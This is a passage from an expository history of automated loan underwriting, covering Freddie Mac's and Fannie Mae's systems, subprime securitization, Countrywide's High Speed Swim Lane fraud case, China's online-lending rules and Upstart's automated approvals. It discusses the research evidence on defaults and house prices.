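On this pool, the underwriters' judgments added nothing useful to the model's rating, as the loans on which they and the software disagreed show most clearly. The 1995 version of the software accepted about a fifth of the pool against the underwriters' advice, and those loans had a delinquency rate of 0.21, the same as loans that both had accepted. It did not accept another 27.5% of the pool that the underwriters had accepted, and those loans had a rate of 1.75, slightly worse than the 1.52 for loans that neither had accepted.

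The results come from Freddie Mac, which built the system and was selling it to lenders. The pool was also unusual, because all the loans came from one lender and one affordable-housing programme, and quality control had already flagged them as a problem. It left out everyone the lender had turned down. If the lender's underwriters had caught the obvious bad risks at that stage, the reviewers had only the harder cases left to sort. The 2000 version also had an advantage, because Freddie Mac built it after most of these loans had had time to succeed or fail. Applications were not assigned to people or software at random, as they were in later experiments in other kinds of lending. Even so, six months of expert review did no better than chance, which is a poor result for the underwriters.

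Freddie Mac's researchers attributed the rise in the accept rate from 44.8% to 87.3% to a more accurate tool and the company's growing confidence in it. Better accuracy can't fully explain the rise, because the delinquency rate of accepted loans more than tripled, from 0.21 to 0.70. If the 2000 version accepted everything that the 1995 version had, the loans it added must have had a delinquency rate of about 1.2, which is worse than the pool's average and nearly six times the rate of the original group. The loans accepted by the 2000 version still performed better on average than those accepted by human underwriters. But Freddie Mac was now also choosing to accept more risk, a policy decision that the test could not show to be right or wrong.

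The new versions also accepted more low- and moderate-income applicants. In *Automated Underwriting*, Gates, Waldron and Zorn (2003), all at Freddie Mac, ran the system's 2002 applications through its older versions. The 1995 version would have accepted 51.8% of low- and moderate-income households, and the 2002 version accepted 83.4%. Freddie Mac had also loosened the system in 2001, after finding that some loans on the border between prime and subprime had performed well for several years. It expected the change to benefit about 1.5 million borrowers over the next five years (Freddie Mac, 2002).

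### What "accept" and "caution" meant

To use Loan Prospector, a lender or broker typed in the details of the borrower, the loan and the property, and got an answer within minutes. "Accept" meant that Freddie Mac would buy the loan without further analysis. The system could not turn a borrower away. "Caution" was what credit scoring calls a referral, meaning that a person had to underwrite the file, and Freddie Mac might still buy the loan afterwards.

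The lender still made the loan and could refuse an applicant the system had accepted, but it had little reason to, since it could sell the loan at once. Some lenders ran every application through one of the two systems and used underwriters only for those it did not accept. They also did this for loans they meant to keep, because an "accept" indicated that the loan met the standard for prime borrowers.

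Lenders remained responsible for verification. Credit Slips' *Automated Underwriting* (2006) warned that an automated recommendation was invalid if the underwriter had ignored red flags, failed to check the data or committed fraud. The GSEs could make a lender buy back a loan it had underwritten incorrectly. Buybacks were the main control on the lender's part of the work, but they could happen only after the loan had been made, and the GSEs demanded them only occasionally until house prices fell in the late 2000s. The GSEs then demanded many more, which probably contributed to longer loan processing times. In 2012 they began to limit how long a new loan was subject to a buyback demand.

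Checks on borrowers' information had already become lighter. In the late 1990s a Fannie Mae vice president said in American Banker's *Underwriting Software Turning Small Lenders Into Bigger Competitors* that a fifth to a quarter of the company's new loans needed only a spoken confirmation of the borrower's job, whereas the old method required a pay stub or tax form from every borrower. A model can learn from past loans which borrowers default, but its estimates depend on new borrowers' income figures being as reliable as those in the old files. If lenders check less, the new figures may become less reliable over time, and the score would not show the change.

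The manual guidelines were public, but the formulas in both automated systems were company secrets, which made them hard for outsiders to examine. In mid-2000, after complaints from borrowers and lenders, the GSEs released some information about the formulas. Freddie Mac listed 14 factors and named the borrower's equity, the type of loan and credit scores as the three most important. The debt-to-income ratio was on the list but not in the top three. Fannie Mae listed ten factors and put a measure of "payment shock", the increase from the borrower's old housing costs to the new ones, in last place.

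### Five years to a majority

Nine companies used Loan Prospector when it came out in February 1995. It evaluated 38,248 loans that year and 528,809 in 1997. The Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae systems together still handled less than a quarter of eligible loans in the first half of 1997.

During the 1998 refinancing boom, Loan Prospector's volume quadrupled to 2.07 million loans, and National Mortgage News reported that lenders would put more than two million through Desktop Underwriter that year. The software could handle the extra loans immediately, whereas in earlier booms lenders had to find and train underwriters for work that might last only months. Mortgages took two months on average to close during the 1992–93 boom, and Gates and colleagues name that bottleneck as a main reason for developing the systems.

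Worries about discrimination also helped the case for automated underwriting. A Boston Fed study had drawn attention to unequal treatment of minority mortgage applicants, and policymakers wanted more objective decisions. At first, though, they distrusted the software too. Senator Carol Moseley Braun asked both companies for written assurances that it would be good for borrowers.

Cost was the main obstacle to adoption. Freddie Mac advertised savings of $300 to $650 a loan, but in late 1995 an approval from Loan Prospector cost the lender about $400. Lenders also had to pay for equipment and training. "We love LP, but it's still not cost-effective," a representative of the lender InterFirst told a trade magazine. Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae each used their own data standards, so many lenders had trouble connecting the new system to the software they used for the rest of the loan process.

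Freddie Mac would not accept Desktop Underwriter's decisions, and Fannie Mae would not accept Loan Prospector's, so a lender that wanted to compare the two companies' offers had to pay for both systems. Most lenders chose one, usually the one owned by the company they already sold to. Fleet Mortgage, which sold about 60% of its loans to Fannie Mae, started with Desktop Underwriter for that reason. Tying the software to loan sales encouraged lenders to adopt it but also gave them a reason to wait.

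Johnson and Tzur-Ilan report that in 2000 each system handled 56% of the loans its company bought. Usage reached just over 60% in 2001 and levelled off. These figures understate automation because from the late 1990s both companies let some large lenders use other systems. Mortgage lenders automated faster than consumer lenders had, partly because credit bureaus and scores already existed, and partly because two buyers could set the terms for thousands of lenders.

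### The systems up to 2026

The two systems remained in use after the housing crash. About two-thirds of the mortgages US lenders made in 2023 went through one or the other, according to Johnson and Tzur-Ilan. Gao, Yi and Zhang (2024), in *Algorithmic Underwriting in High Risk Mortgage Markets*, say that almost all lenders use automated underwriting for some part of their lending.

People still decide some of the cases that the software does not approve. In data on 2018 and 2019 applications, lenders made some loans that the system had not recommended for approval, and these took about six days longer to close than loans without automated underwriting. According to *Fannie Mae Guidelines*, a summary of the rules by the advice site Homebuyer.com, lenders must still check the supporting paperwork after an approval, and must resubmit the application if the borrower's finances or the loan terms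 change significantly. *Fannie Mae Guidelines* also describes a system that weighs all the risks together, as the Gold Measure Worksheet did.

Lenders have gained some say over the rules through a version called Custom DU, which lets a lender write its own underwriting policy as rules, without a programmer, and apply it to every branch. Krovvidy (2008), in *Custom DU*, presents this as a way to control policy centrally when lending is spread out. Local offices lose discretion, while the lender's head office regains some of the authority over policy that had gone to the GSEs.

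In 2006 Credit Slips complained that automated underwriting ignored rent and utility payments and could not assess people with little or no credit history, which shut out many minority and lower-income borrowers. Fannie Mae has since widened the data Desktop Underwriter can consider. The National Association of Realtors (2025) lists rent payments, cash flow and self-employment income among the data that can help lenders find more creditworthy borrowers.

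### Did the software raise house prices?

Economists agree that the new systems let people borrow more relative to their incomes, but not on whether the increase was large enough to affect house prices.

Foote and colleagues found that the relationship between income and mortgage size weakened during the 1990s, as people with lower incomes took on larger mortgages than people with similar incomes had before. They attribute this to the relaxed debt limits. The main beneficiaries were young people with some college education, whose incomes were low but likely to rise, and who could now buy a house sooner. Foote and colleagues consider the overall effect modest. In the 2000s, mortgages grew by the same proportion at every income level. They argue that looser lending standards should have helped lower-income borrowers the most, so the boom must have come from a widespread belief that prices would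 keep rising.

In a paper revised in 2026, Johnson and Tzur-Ilan separate the effect of new underwriting rules from the effect of working faster by comparing early users of the two systems. Loan Prospector applied new statistical rules from the start, while Desktop Underwriter applied the old ones until about 1997. Both groups of lenders automated at about the same time, and which system a lender chose depended mostly on which company it already sold loans to.

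Processing times fell less than the companies had hoped. Fannie Mae had aimed to cut processing from eight weeks to five days. Early Loan Prospector users closed home-purchase loans 3.6 days faster than similar lenders without either system, and early Desktop Underwriter users closed them 3.0 days faster. Loan Prospector sped up denials more, by about 11 days. Foote and colleagues find a larger reduction for refinancing, about ten business days compared with the period before 1995, but their figure is a trend over time, so it includes the effects of every other change in the industry.

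The new rules had a clearer effect on the size of loans. Among borrowers in the same postal area and income group, lenders on Loan Prospector made about 10% more loans above 2.5 times the borrower's income than lenders on Desktop Underwriter. The average loan, initially about twice the borrower's annual income, grew by about 5% of that income. Lower-income borrowers did not gain more than others.

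House prices then rose faster where Loan Prospector lenders did more business. Where these lenders' market share was 4.4 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher, prices were 1.8% higher after three years. Prices in these places had not been growing faster before 1994. Prices did not rise significantly in areas with more early Desktop Underwriter lenders, which suggests that the looser rules, rather than automation itself, were responsible.

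To estimate the national effect, Johnson and Tzur-Ilan assume that later adopters had the same effect as the first ones, and arrive at 16% growth in house prices between 1993 and 2005. They warn that the assumptions are strong. A lender that can offer bigger loans may draw buyers to one area, but if every lender does so at once, interest rates could rise and cancel some of the effect. The estimates are also sensitive to method. The paper's first draft, *Financial Technology and the 1990s Housing Boom*, attributed more than half of the growth in house prices from 1993 to 2002 to the systems, along with an 18% rise in large loans, compared with 10% in the later version.

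Johnson and Tzur-Ilan have the stronger evidence on the local effect, because they compare lenders that differed mainly in the rules they applied. Their result also weakens the inference that Foote and colleagues draw from the 2000s. If looser rules increased borrowing at every income level, then growth at every income level can't rule out looser rules as a cause. But this doesn't show that the software caused the boom. In the national calculation, adoption levels off after 2000 and each lender's effect stops growing after three years, so the systems had finished pushing prices up by about 2003, before the last and most extreme years of the boom.

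Lenders' use of the same underwriting software may also have made local housing markets move together. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan find that after 1994, house prices became more closely correlated in pairs of counties where different lenders used Loan Prospector. The correlation rose by about one percentage point for a typical difference in exposure. When each lender had its own underwriters, a lapse in standards stayed mostly with that lender, but an update to Loan Prospector reached all its users at once.

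In another draft, Foote and colleagues take a position between the two. They find that the systems had only a small effect on house prices in the 1990s but may have allowed the later boom to grow. The old debt limits restricted how much buyers could borrow against a given income, even if they were sure that prices would keep rising. The automated systems let buyers at all income levels act on that belief with larger and larger loans.

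## Subprime mortgages and Countrywide's removal of underwriters

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac designed their underwriting systems for loans they were willing to buy. Subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with a higher risk of default, mostly went to other buyers. Investment banks bought these mortgages from lenders, pooled thousands of them and sold investors a claim on the borrowers' payments, a process called securitization. *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2007) reports that subprime lending grew from $65 billion in 1995 to $500 billion in 2005. The securitized share rose from less than 30% in 1995 to over 80% in 2006.

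### Automated approval with weaker facts

Richard Bitner, who owned a subprime lender from 2000 to 2005, recalls in a HousingWire opinion piece that automated approval was rare when he started but that most subprime lenders had some form of it by 2004. *Subprime's own HAL 9000*, The Real Deal's March 2007 summary of a New York Times article, reported that up to 40% of subprime loans used automated underwriting. That figure is an upper limit given without a method, and it doesn't show how many of the loans a person also reviewed.

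Some smaller lenders had no system of their own for unusual loans, so they used Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's. According to the finance blog Calculated Risk (2007), neither system could properly assess these loans, and the firms buying the loans added their own rules.

The credit scores, incomes and house values that went into automated approvals also became less reliable. Bitner gives the example of a borrower with a credit score of 590 who qualifies to borrow the full price of a house. Three weeks later the lender orders a new credit report, which shows a score of 550, and the loan falls through. His underwriters used to turn down 10–15% of brokered loans for this reason. Automated systems let the lender rely on the broker's older report instead. Most investors accepted reports up to 60 days old, but GMAC Residential Funding's system, Assetwise, accepted them for 120 days, long enough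 for a borrower to fall behind on every account.

Checks on income weakened too. Bitner (2010) told the commission investigating the financial crisis that lenders had created stated-income loans, which required no proof of income, for self-employed people with large down payments and excellent credit. Countrywide later offered them with no down payment to self-employed borrowers with credit scores of 620 and to wage earners with scores of 640. The interest rate was only three-eighths of a percentage point higher than on a loan with proof of income, or about $750 a year on a $200,000 loan, so brokers had little reason to collect tax returns and pay stubs. At Ameriquest, another large subprime lender, an automated system cut more than half of the 50 steps in processing a loan. CIO Insight's *Ameriquest* (2005) reported that some of those steps had been checks on facts such as the borrower's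 salary.

Bitner says that more than 70% of the brokered files his company reviewed from 2003 to 2005 were deceptive, fraudulent or misleading in some way. That figure is one lender's recollection and covers a wide range of faults. He is more specific about appraisals, saying that about half were up to 10% too high, which investors tolerated, and the rest were inflated by more. If an appraiser values a $200,000 house at $220,000, a loan of $198,000 looks like 90% of the house's value but is really 99%. Freddie Mac's Gold Measure Worksheet had treated a difference of that size as a large increase in risk.

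Brokers arranged 59.3% of subprime loans in 2005, according to trade figures in Frankel (2009), *The risk of relying on reputational capital*. When a loan was too large for the value of the house, they routinely asked the lender for a waiver (a low-side override). New Century, one of the largest subprime lenders, made little effort to check whether the broker had a good reason. Its staff still had the authority to refuse, but neither they nor the brokers earned anything when a loan was refused.

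### The jump at a score of 620

Lenders that planned to sell their loans had less reason to screen borrowers carefully. Keys and colleagues tested whether they did screen less by comparing borrowers on either side of a FICO score of 620. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had advised caution below this score, and private investors adopted it as a rule of thumb. A loan to someone with a score of 621 was therefore easier to sell than a loan to someone with 619, though the two borrowers were almost equally risky. Comparing sold loans with loans that lenders kept would not have worked, because lenders might sell a different kind of loan.

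The study covered more than a million home-purchase loans from 2001 to 2006. Among loans with little documentation, lenders had securitized more than twice as many just above a credit score of 620 as just below it. The loans just above the line defaulted more, although they should have performed slightly better. Their default rate within two years was higher by roughly half a percentage point to one point, or 10–25% of the 5% average. Interest rates and other loan terms did not jump at 620, so they could not explain the gap.

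Keys and colleagues attribute the jump in the default rate to what they call soft information. An investor can see a credit score and the size of a down payment, but not a loan officer's doubts about whether the borrower will still have a job next year. The lender pays to find this out and gets nothing extra for it when it sells the loan. Loans with full documentation support this explanation. The number of these loans that were securitized doubled at a score of 600, but their default rate did not jump, probably because the file already contained proof of income and assets.

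Bubb and Kaufman (2011) dispute the link with securitization. They argue that lenders examined borrowers below 620 more closely because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had told them to, and that the two companies enforced the guideline through software, contracts and monitoring. On this view, lenders would have examined borrowers above 620 less closely even for loans they intended to keep. The database behind the original study contained only securitized loans, so it could not show whether lenders kept a larger share of the loans below 620. In Bubb and Kaufman's sample of loans small enough for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy, the share sold did not jump at 620. Keys and colleagues replied that this mixed two markets, and that private investors applied the 620 rule only to loans with little documentation.

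Evidence from two states favours Keys and colleagues. New Jersey and Georgia passed laws against predatory lending that temporarily made it harder to securitize such loans. The jumps in loan numbers and defaults shrank while the states strictly enforced the laws, and returned after the states repealed them. A national guideline cannot easily explain that pattern. But both sides agree that lenders looked less carefully at borrowers whose scores cleared a fixed number, even though they disagree about why.

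### Why the default models failed

A lender that stops checking applicants also makes the statistical models built on its old loans less accurate. Suppose 100 applicants have the same credit score and down payment, and ten of them would default. A careful lender calls employers, spots six of the ten and turns them away. It makes 94 loans, of which four default, and a model fitted to these loans predicts that about 4% of such borrowers will default. Then the lender begins selling its loans and stops calling employers. It lends to all 100, and 10% default, but the model still predicts 4% because the credit scores and down payments are the same and it has no data on the calls.

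Rajan, Seru and Vig tested this idea in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (2009), using securitized subprime loans made between 1997 and 2006. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006, so loan officers' other information had less and less effect on the rate. This alone does not prove that selling loans was the cause, since a lender that replaced its officers' pricing with a table of rates would produce the same pattern.

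The economists then fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000, when lenders securitized relatively few, and used it to predict defaults on later loans. The model predicted too few defaults, and the error grew as securitization increased. The errors were largest for borrowers with low scores, small down payments and little documentation, for whom a loan officer's extra knowledge would have mattered most. As a check, the economists fitted a model to low-documentation loans from the early years and used it to predict defaults on 1999 and 2000 loans. Its average error was about zero.

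Falling house prices also caused defaults that the model could not have predicted. When Rajan and colleagues updated the model over time and allowed for price changes in each state, about half of the error remained, which is consistent with both explanations. The rating agency Standard & Poor's made a similar correction in November 2007, when it raised its predicted defaults on loans without documentation by about 60%.

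### Countrywide's High Speed Swim Lane

Countrywide was the largest subprime lender, making at least $97.2 billion of subprime loans from 2005 to 2007, according to the Center for Public Integrity. When the subprime market collapsed in 2007, Countrywide's subprime division, Full Spectrum Lending, switched to making prime loans for sale to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. That August, it introduced a faster process called the High Speed Swim Lane, or HSSL, which employees called the "Hustle".

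Most of the public record of the Hustle comes from a lawsuit that Edward O'Donnell, a former Countrywide executive, filed in 2012 and the US government took up. The most quoted figures come from the government's claims before trial, which are separate from the evidence it presented to the jury and from the final ruling.

At trial the government presented evidence about how the work changed. The government's appeal brief, *Brief for Plaintiff-Appellee* (Bharara, Armand and colleagues, 2015), describes the steps for a loan marked "Accept" by CLUES, Countrywide's automated underwriting system. The last row comes from the government's earlier complaint.

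| Step | Before the Hustle | Under the Hustle |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the borrower's data | Loan processor | Loan processor |
| Judge the risk | CLUES | CLUES |
| Check the data that went in | Underwriter | The same loan processor |
| Clear the remaining conditions and approve closing | Underwriter | The same loan processor |
| Make a final independent check before funding | Compliance specialist | Nobody |

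CLUES's role did not change. Countrywide gave the underwriters' authority to clerks, who checked their own data entry and gave final approval to every loan. The process was therefore not fully automated, but nobody independent verified the facts behind the system's answer. For stated-income loans, the clerks also had to judge whether the income a borrower claimed was plausible, which trained underwriters had done before. Countrywide suspended its training requirements to get the process running, and later relaxed them because too few clerks could pass.

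The division also set a goal of 30 loans a month for each clerk and paid bonuses for volume and speed. Rebecca Mairone, its chief operating officer, suspended the pay penalties for poor-quality work. In November 2007 she ended the mandatory checklists and stopped notifying clerks of their errors. The complaint added that clerks at one centre in Texas could not go home until they had cleared at least one loan for closing.

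According to the complaint, Countrywide aimed to process a loan in 10–15 days instead of 45–60, and some in a single day. A pilot had tested speed but not quality, according to the government's brief, and the division expanded the process to riskier loans in October even though the first quality reports were poor. These included stated-income loans and others below the prime standard. The complaint quotes a September 2007 email from Mairone about moving "all loans" into the process.

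### The defect rates

Judge Jed Rakoff's 2013 opinion in *United States of America v. Countrywide Financial Corporation* sets out the government's allegations, which he had to treat as true when deciding whether the case could proceed. His 2015 opinion in *United States of America ex rel. Edward O'Donnell v. Countrywide Financial Corporation*, written after the trial, reviews the evidence the jury heard. In Countrywide's internal reviews, "high risk" meant that a loan had serious problems that could make it ineligible for sale if nobody fixed them, and "severely unsatisfactory" meant that it was ineligible.

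| Loans reviewed | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot loans | 41% high risk | Trial evidence |
| Hustle loans, autumn 2007 | Over 80% high risk | Trial evidence |
| All Hustle loans, January 2008 | 57% materially defective | Allegation |
| Stated-income Hustle loans, January 2008 | Nearly 70% materially defective | Allegation |
| The division's loans after funding, early 2008 | About 30% severely unsatisfactory | Trial evidence |
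| Hustle loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | 42.8% materially defective | Testimony by government experts |

The complaint gave 4–5% as the industry's normal defect rate after closing. Countrywide sold at least 28,882 Hustle loans to the two companies. The experts' rate, which came from a random sample, implies that about 12,400 of those loans were defective.

Countrywide's reviewers still found the problems, but the division corrected only 5% of the errors behind the "high risk" ratings before it funded the loans. The reviewers could report on a loan but, unlike the underwriters before them, could not hold it back. In November Mairone ordered that their reports go to her alone.

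### The defendants' case and the appeal

The bank's lawyers argued that the internal reviews before funding had measured procedural slips rather than bad loans, and that the Hustle loans were no worse than Countrywide's other loans. Strassberg, Harrington and colleagues (2015) say in *Reply Brief of Defendants-Appellants* that a comparison would have shown no difference in defects or delinquencies. The government's statistician had begun such a comparison and then told the underwriting expert to stop. The statistician told Judge Rakoff, outside the jury's presence, that the finished review would have shown a higher defect rate among the other loans. Rakoff did not allow the defence to put this to the jury.

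The government replied that the quality of other loans was irrelevant, since selling more bad loans would not excuse selling these. That is a reasonable answer to a charge of fraud, but it doesn't show that removing underwriters made the loans worse. Some evidence suggests it did, including an internal review that blamed the new procedures and a defect rate more than twice that of Countrywide's other divisions. Without a fair comparison with loans that underwriters had checked, the size of the effect is unknown. During the proceedings, Rakoff described the case as "one of the closer cases I've seen in a long time", though he later called the evidence of misrepresentation overwhelming.

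In October 2013 the jury found Countrywide, its new owner Bank of America and Mairone liable for fraud. Rakoff imposed penalties of $1.27 billion on the companies and $1 million on Mairone. The Second Circuit reversed the judgment in *United States ex rel. O'Donnell v. Countrywide Home Loans, Inc.* (2016), and nobody had to pay.

The appeals judges gave the example of a supplier who promises in a contract that every future delivery will meet a standard, means it at the time, and later knowingly ships bad goods without saying so. The court held that this is a deliberate breach of contract, but that it is fraud only if the supplier already intended to break the promise when making it. The government had offered no proof that anyone at Countrywide intended to break its contracts with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac when it signed them. The court took the government's evidence about the loans as given,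 so it did not find that they were sound, and it did not resolve the dispute over the missing comparison.

### What came back after the crash

Countrywide shut down the Hustle in May 2008. Much of the subprime industry was already gone by then, and six subprime lenders, including New Century, had filed for bankruptcy between December 2006 and April 2007. Those bankruptcies also exposed a weakness in buybacks, the usual remedy for bad loans. Subprime lenders had promised to buy back defective loans, but Frankel notes that they had not set aside enough capital to do so.

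Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had more success with large banks. According to the government's complaint, Bank of America paid billions of dollars to settle their buyback claims. The threat of more claims gave lenders a reason to check files again before closing, which probably slowed lending. It made neglecting their existing duty to verify the facts more expensive, though the two companies did not take back any decisions themselves.

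In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress required mortgage lenders to make a reasonable, good-faith judgement that a borrower could repay. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which the act created, put this requirement into effect in January 2014 through its ability-to-repay rule. Lenders must consider a borrower's income or assets, debts and credit history, and confirm income and assets from reliable third-party records. This ended the ordinary stated-income loan for people buying a home to live in. The rule does not require a person to do the checking or approve the loan.

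It even gave automated approval a new legal use. Lenders got strong protection from lawsuits over "qualified mortgages", which at first generally limited a borrower's debt payments to 43% of income. Until 2022, a loan above that limit could still qualify if Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac was allowed to buy it, and a lender could show this with an approval from either company's automated system.

The end of the Hustle reversed the removal of underwriters at one lender, and buybacks gave underwriters at other lenders more to check. But most of the changes after the crash tightened the rules on what lenders had to verify and left software to judge risk.

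## Online lenders that approve loans with no human involved

Countrywide's fast process still assigned a clerk to every loan. Some online lenders have since automated both of the loan officer's jobs, judging the applicant and checking the facts. MYbank, which lends to small businesses in China, and Upstart, which arranges consumer loans in the United States, both advertise loan approval without human involvement.

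The Countrywide case left open how much speed itself harms the quality of loans, because nobody made a fair comparison with slower ones. *The Role of Technology in Mortgage Lending* (2019), by the economists Andreas Fuster, Matthew Plosser, Philipp Schnabl and James Vickery, makes that comparison for lenders that took the whole mortgage application online. These lenders' share of US mortgage lending grew from 2% in 2010 to 8% in 2016. They processed applications about 20% faster than other lenders, once differences between loans, borrowers and places are accounted for, and their loans did not default more often.

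A lender can speed up the paperwork without making worse loans. But the online mortgage lenders in the study still had underwriters, who worked in central offices with software to help them, so the study did not test what happens when nobody looks at the file.

### MYbank

MYbank opened in 2015 with the backing of Jack Ma, founder of the online retailer Alibaba. It describes its small-business loans as "310": three minutes to apply, one second to approve and zero people involved. Fortune (2019) reported that it had lent 2 trillion yuan ($290 billion) to nearly 16 million small companies by mid-2019. That averages about 125,000 yuan ($18,000) per company over four years, but the typical loan was probably smaller because a company can borrow more than once.

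MYbank's risk system analyses more than 3,000 variables, including real-time payments data. American banks had scored small firms on the owner's personal credit history, but MYbank can also see the money coming into the business. This helps it verify information as well as judge credit risk, since a shop does not have to state its sales if the bank can see customers paying. Payment records are harder to invent than an answer on a form, though an owner could still ask friends to make fake purchases.

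Fortune put MYbank's default rate at about 1%. That is low, but the bank was young and growing, and new loans lower the default rate until the borrowers have had time to default. If a bank with two defaults among 100 loans makes another 100 loans, its rate falls from 2% to 1%.

MYbank has since extended its use of AI and now uses it in credit risk and other core operations. Zheng Bo, who manages the bank's AI department, told Fintech News Singapore (2025) that the technology could bring financial services to small firms that had struggled to get them.

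### China's rules for partner banks

In other Chinese online loans, a platform found the borrowers and a bank supplied much of the money, so the bank could end up relying on the platform's judgment of who was creditworthy. Draft rules in May 2020 made the bank primarily responsible for complying with regulation and required it to sign an agreement setting out what its partner could and could not do, according to China Daily's *Online lending regulations proposed*. The final rules, issued in July, limited an online consumer loan to 200,000 yuan (about $29,000) and one year, according to China Banking News' *China’s Banking Regulator Restricts Individual Consumer Loans to Less than $29,000* (2020).

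In February 2021 the banking regulator went further. DigiChina's *Notice Concerning Further Standardizing Commercial Banks’ Internet Lending Operations* (2021), a translation of the regulator's order, contains these requirements:

- Banks must carry out the important steps in risk assessment themselves and may not outsource them.
- When a bank and a partner fund a loan together, the partner must put up at least 30% of it.
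- A bank's joint loans with any one partner may not exceed 25% of its core capital.
- All of its joint online loans together may not exceed half of its total lending.
- Local banks may lend online only to local customers, unless they have no branches and operate mainly online.

SHINE's *Banks face stricter supervision of Internet loan business* specifies that the steps a bank must keep include credit appraisal and credit approval.

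The 30% rule gives the platform a reason to avoid defaults. Suppose it earns a fee of 100 yuan for arranging a loan that loses 1,800 yuan if the borrower defaults. A platform with no money in the loan profits from every approval, but one with a 30% share loses 540 yuan on each default, more than five times its fee. The rule took effect in January 2022 and allowed existing loans to run to maturity.

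The limit on consumer loans was a reversal because it narrowed what an online lender's system could decide. But the notice mainly moved decision authority from one company to another. A bank could satisfy the ban on outsourcing by using either its own scoring model or loan officers.

### How Upstart's model sets a rate

Upstart, founded in 2012, provides the website, model and checks that banks and credit unions use to make loans. It does not usually lend its own money. According to the credit rating agency KBRA, each partner lends under its own underwriting standards.

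When Upstart asked the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, for assurance that it would not face enforcement action over its model, the CFPB described how the model and the lending partner divide the work. The partner first sets basic eligibility criteria. For each applicant who meets them, the model assigns a maximum loan amount and an interest rate, and the applicant is approved if the rate falls within the range the partner allows. Upstart (2020) told the regulator that the model used education and employment history as well as traditional credit information. The company had reported to the regulator every quarter since 2017.

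To set the rate, the model has to predict the payments a loan will bring in, including losses from defaults and interest lost when borrowers repay early. A simplified version shows the method. Take a one-year loan of $1 on which a borrower who defaults still pays back 20 cents. Let p be the probability of default, r the interest rate and t the return the investor wants. The rate is the value of r that satisfies

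(1 − p) × (1 + r) + 0.2 × p = 1 + t

| Probability of default | Rate for a 10% return | Rate for a 14% return |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.7% | 18.9% |
| 10% | 20.0% | 24.4% |
| 20% | 32.5% | 37.5% |
| 25% | 40.0% | 45.3% |

If the partner allows rates of up to 36%, the applicant with a 20% chance of default gets a loan when investors want a 10% return, but the same applicant is refused when they want 14%. At a 10% return, the rate limit excludes anyone whose chance of default is above about 22%. At 14%, it excludes anyone above about 19%. The people who set the rate limit and the target return therefore decide how risky a borrower can be and still get a loan, although they never see an application.

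### Checking identity and income

Upstart also uses models to verify identity and income and to detect fraud, including loan stacking, in which a borrower takes loans from several lenders at about the same time, before any lender can see the other loans. Upstart claims very low fraud rates in its *Form 10-Q/A* (2026) for the second quarter of 2026.

The company still pays people to do some of this work. It spent $100 million, largely on staff, to verify borrowers and service their loans in the first half of 2026. That is about $102 for each new loan, down from $120 a year earlier. The total includes servicing older loans, so checking a new loan costs less than that.

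Failed checks can also cost Upstart money, because it may have to buy back a loan that involved identity theft or did not meet the terms it had promised. These buybacks and related payments came to $35.6 million in the first half of 2026, up from an immaterial amount in the same period of 2025. The total includes faults other than fraud and is only about 0.2% of the $17 billion of loans that buyers then held, but the rise deserves attention because Upstart relies on software to check the facts. Buybacks protect investors only while the seller can pay, as the subprime bankruptcies showed. Upstart had $456 million of unrestricted cash at the end of June 2026.

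### The automated share

Upstart went public in December 2020. Its *2021 Annual Report* puts the fully automated share of its loans at 69%. The later figures come from its 2026 filing and, for the third quarter of 2025, from Fintool's *Upstart Reports Strong Q3 2025 Results and Provides Q4 2025 Outlook* (2025).

| Period | Loans | Fully automated | Loans needing a person (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
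| 2021 (full year) | 1,314,591 | 69% | 410,000 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 372,599 | 92% | 30,000 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 428,000 | 91% | 39,000 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 558,014 | 91% | 50,000 |

The share of Upstart's loans approved with no human involved rose by 23 percentage points between 2021 and mid-2025 and then stopped rising. Since the number of loans kept growing, the number that needed a person grew too. Upstart expects the share to vary as it adds new kinds of loans.

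Upstart counts a personal loan as fully automated if none of its own staff had to be involved from the first rate request until the money was paid out. For car loans and home equity lines of credit, which let owners borrow against their houses, it considers only the steps up to approval. Some places require a person to act before the money goes out, and some later steps depend on outsiders. A home equity line can therefore count as fully automated even if people handled the closing.

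Upstart's automated share also covers only the loans that borrowers took, so it does not show how often a person looked at the other requests. In the second quarter of 2026, 19.7% of genuine rate requests ended in a loan. Out of every 100 requests, about 18 became loans without anyone at Upstart being involved, and about two became loans with some human help. The other 80 were refused, or the applicant gave up or turned down the offer.

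### Who bears the losses

In the first half of 2026, institutional investors bought 61% of the money lent through Upstart, partner banks and credit unions kept or bought 31%, and Upstart held the other 8%. Upstart held about half of the loans on its own books for research, mainly to test its models on newer products. Companies that did not build the model therefore bear most of the cost of a wrong prediction.

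Some partners own a loan only briefly. Their contracts require them to keep it for at least three days, and Upstart has promised to buy it afterwards. These partners have little reason to examine the borrower, much like the subprime lenders that sold the loans they made. The investors have more reason to care, and they can compare their returns with the target Upstart set when it priced the loan.

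Pape (2026) reports in *Who loses when Upstart becomes its own lender?* that Upstart wants its planned national bank to replace its partner banks as the main lender on its platform, while the loan buyers keep their role. If that happens, fewer outside banks will set the eligibility rules and rate limits.

### 2022: the investors pull back

Upstart had trained its model mostly on data from a period of low interest rates. In 2022 rates rose, defaults exceeded the model's forecasts, and institutional investors supplied less money. Upstart attributes the shortage largely to investors' worries about the economy. Loans became more expensive for every kind of borrower (see the table of rates above), and fewer people wanted them. Shareholders sued that July, alleging that the company had misled them about its business. Upstart denies this, and the case was still open in mid-2026.

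Upstart later began to sign contracts in which investors commit money for longer periods, often with Upstart investing alongside them. By 2026 these contracts supplied more than half of the funding.

The second change was to calibration, because a model built in good times predicts too few defaults once the economy worsens. In 2023 Upstart introduced the Upstart Macro Index, which estimates how much current conditions add to the risk of a personal loan. The baseline is 1.0, and at the end of June 2026 the index was about 1.5, meaning 50% more risk. In the simplified example, an applicant with a 16% chance of default would pay 27% interest at the baseline. At 1.5, the chance of default rises to 24% and the rate to 38%, which is above the partner's limit, so the applicant is refused.

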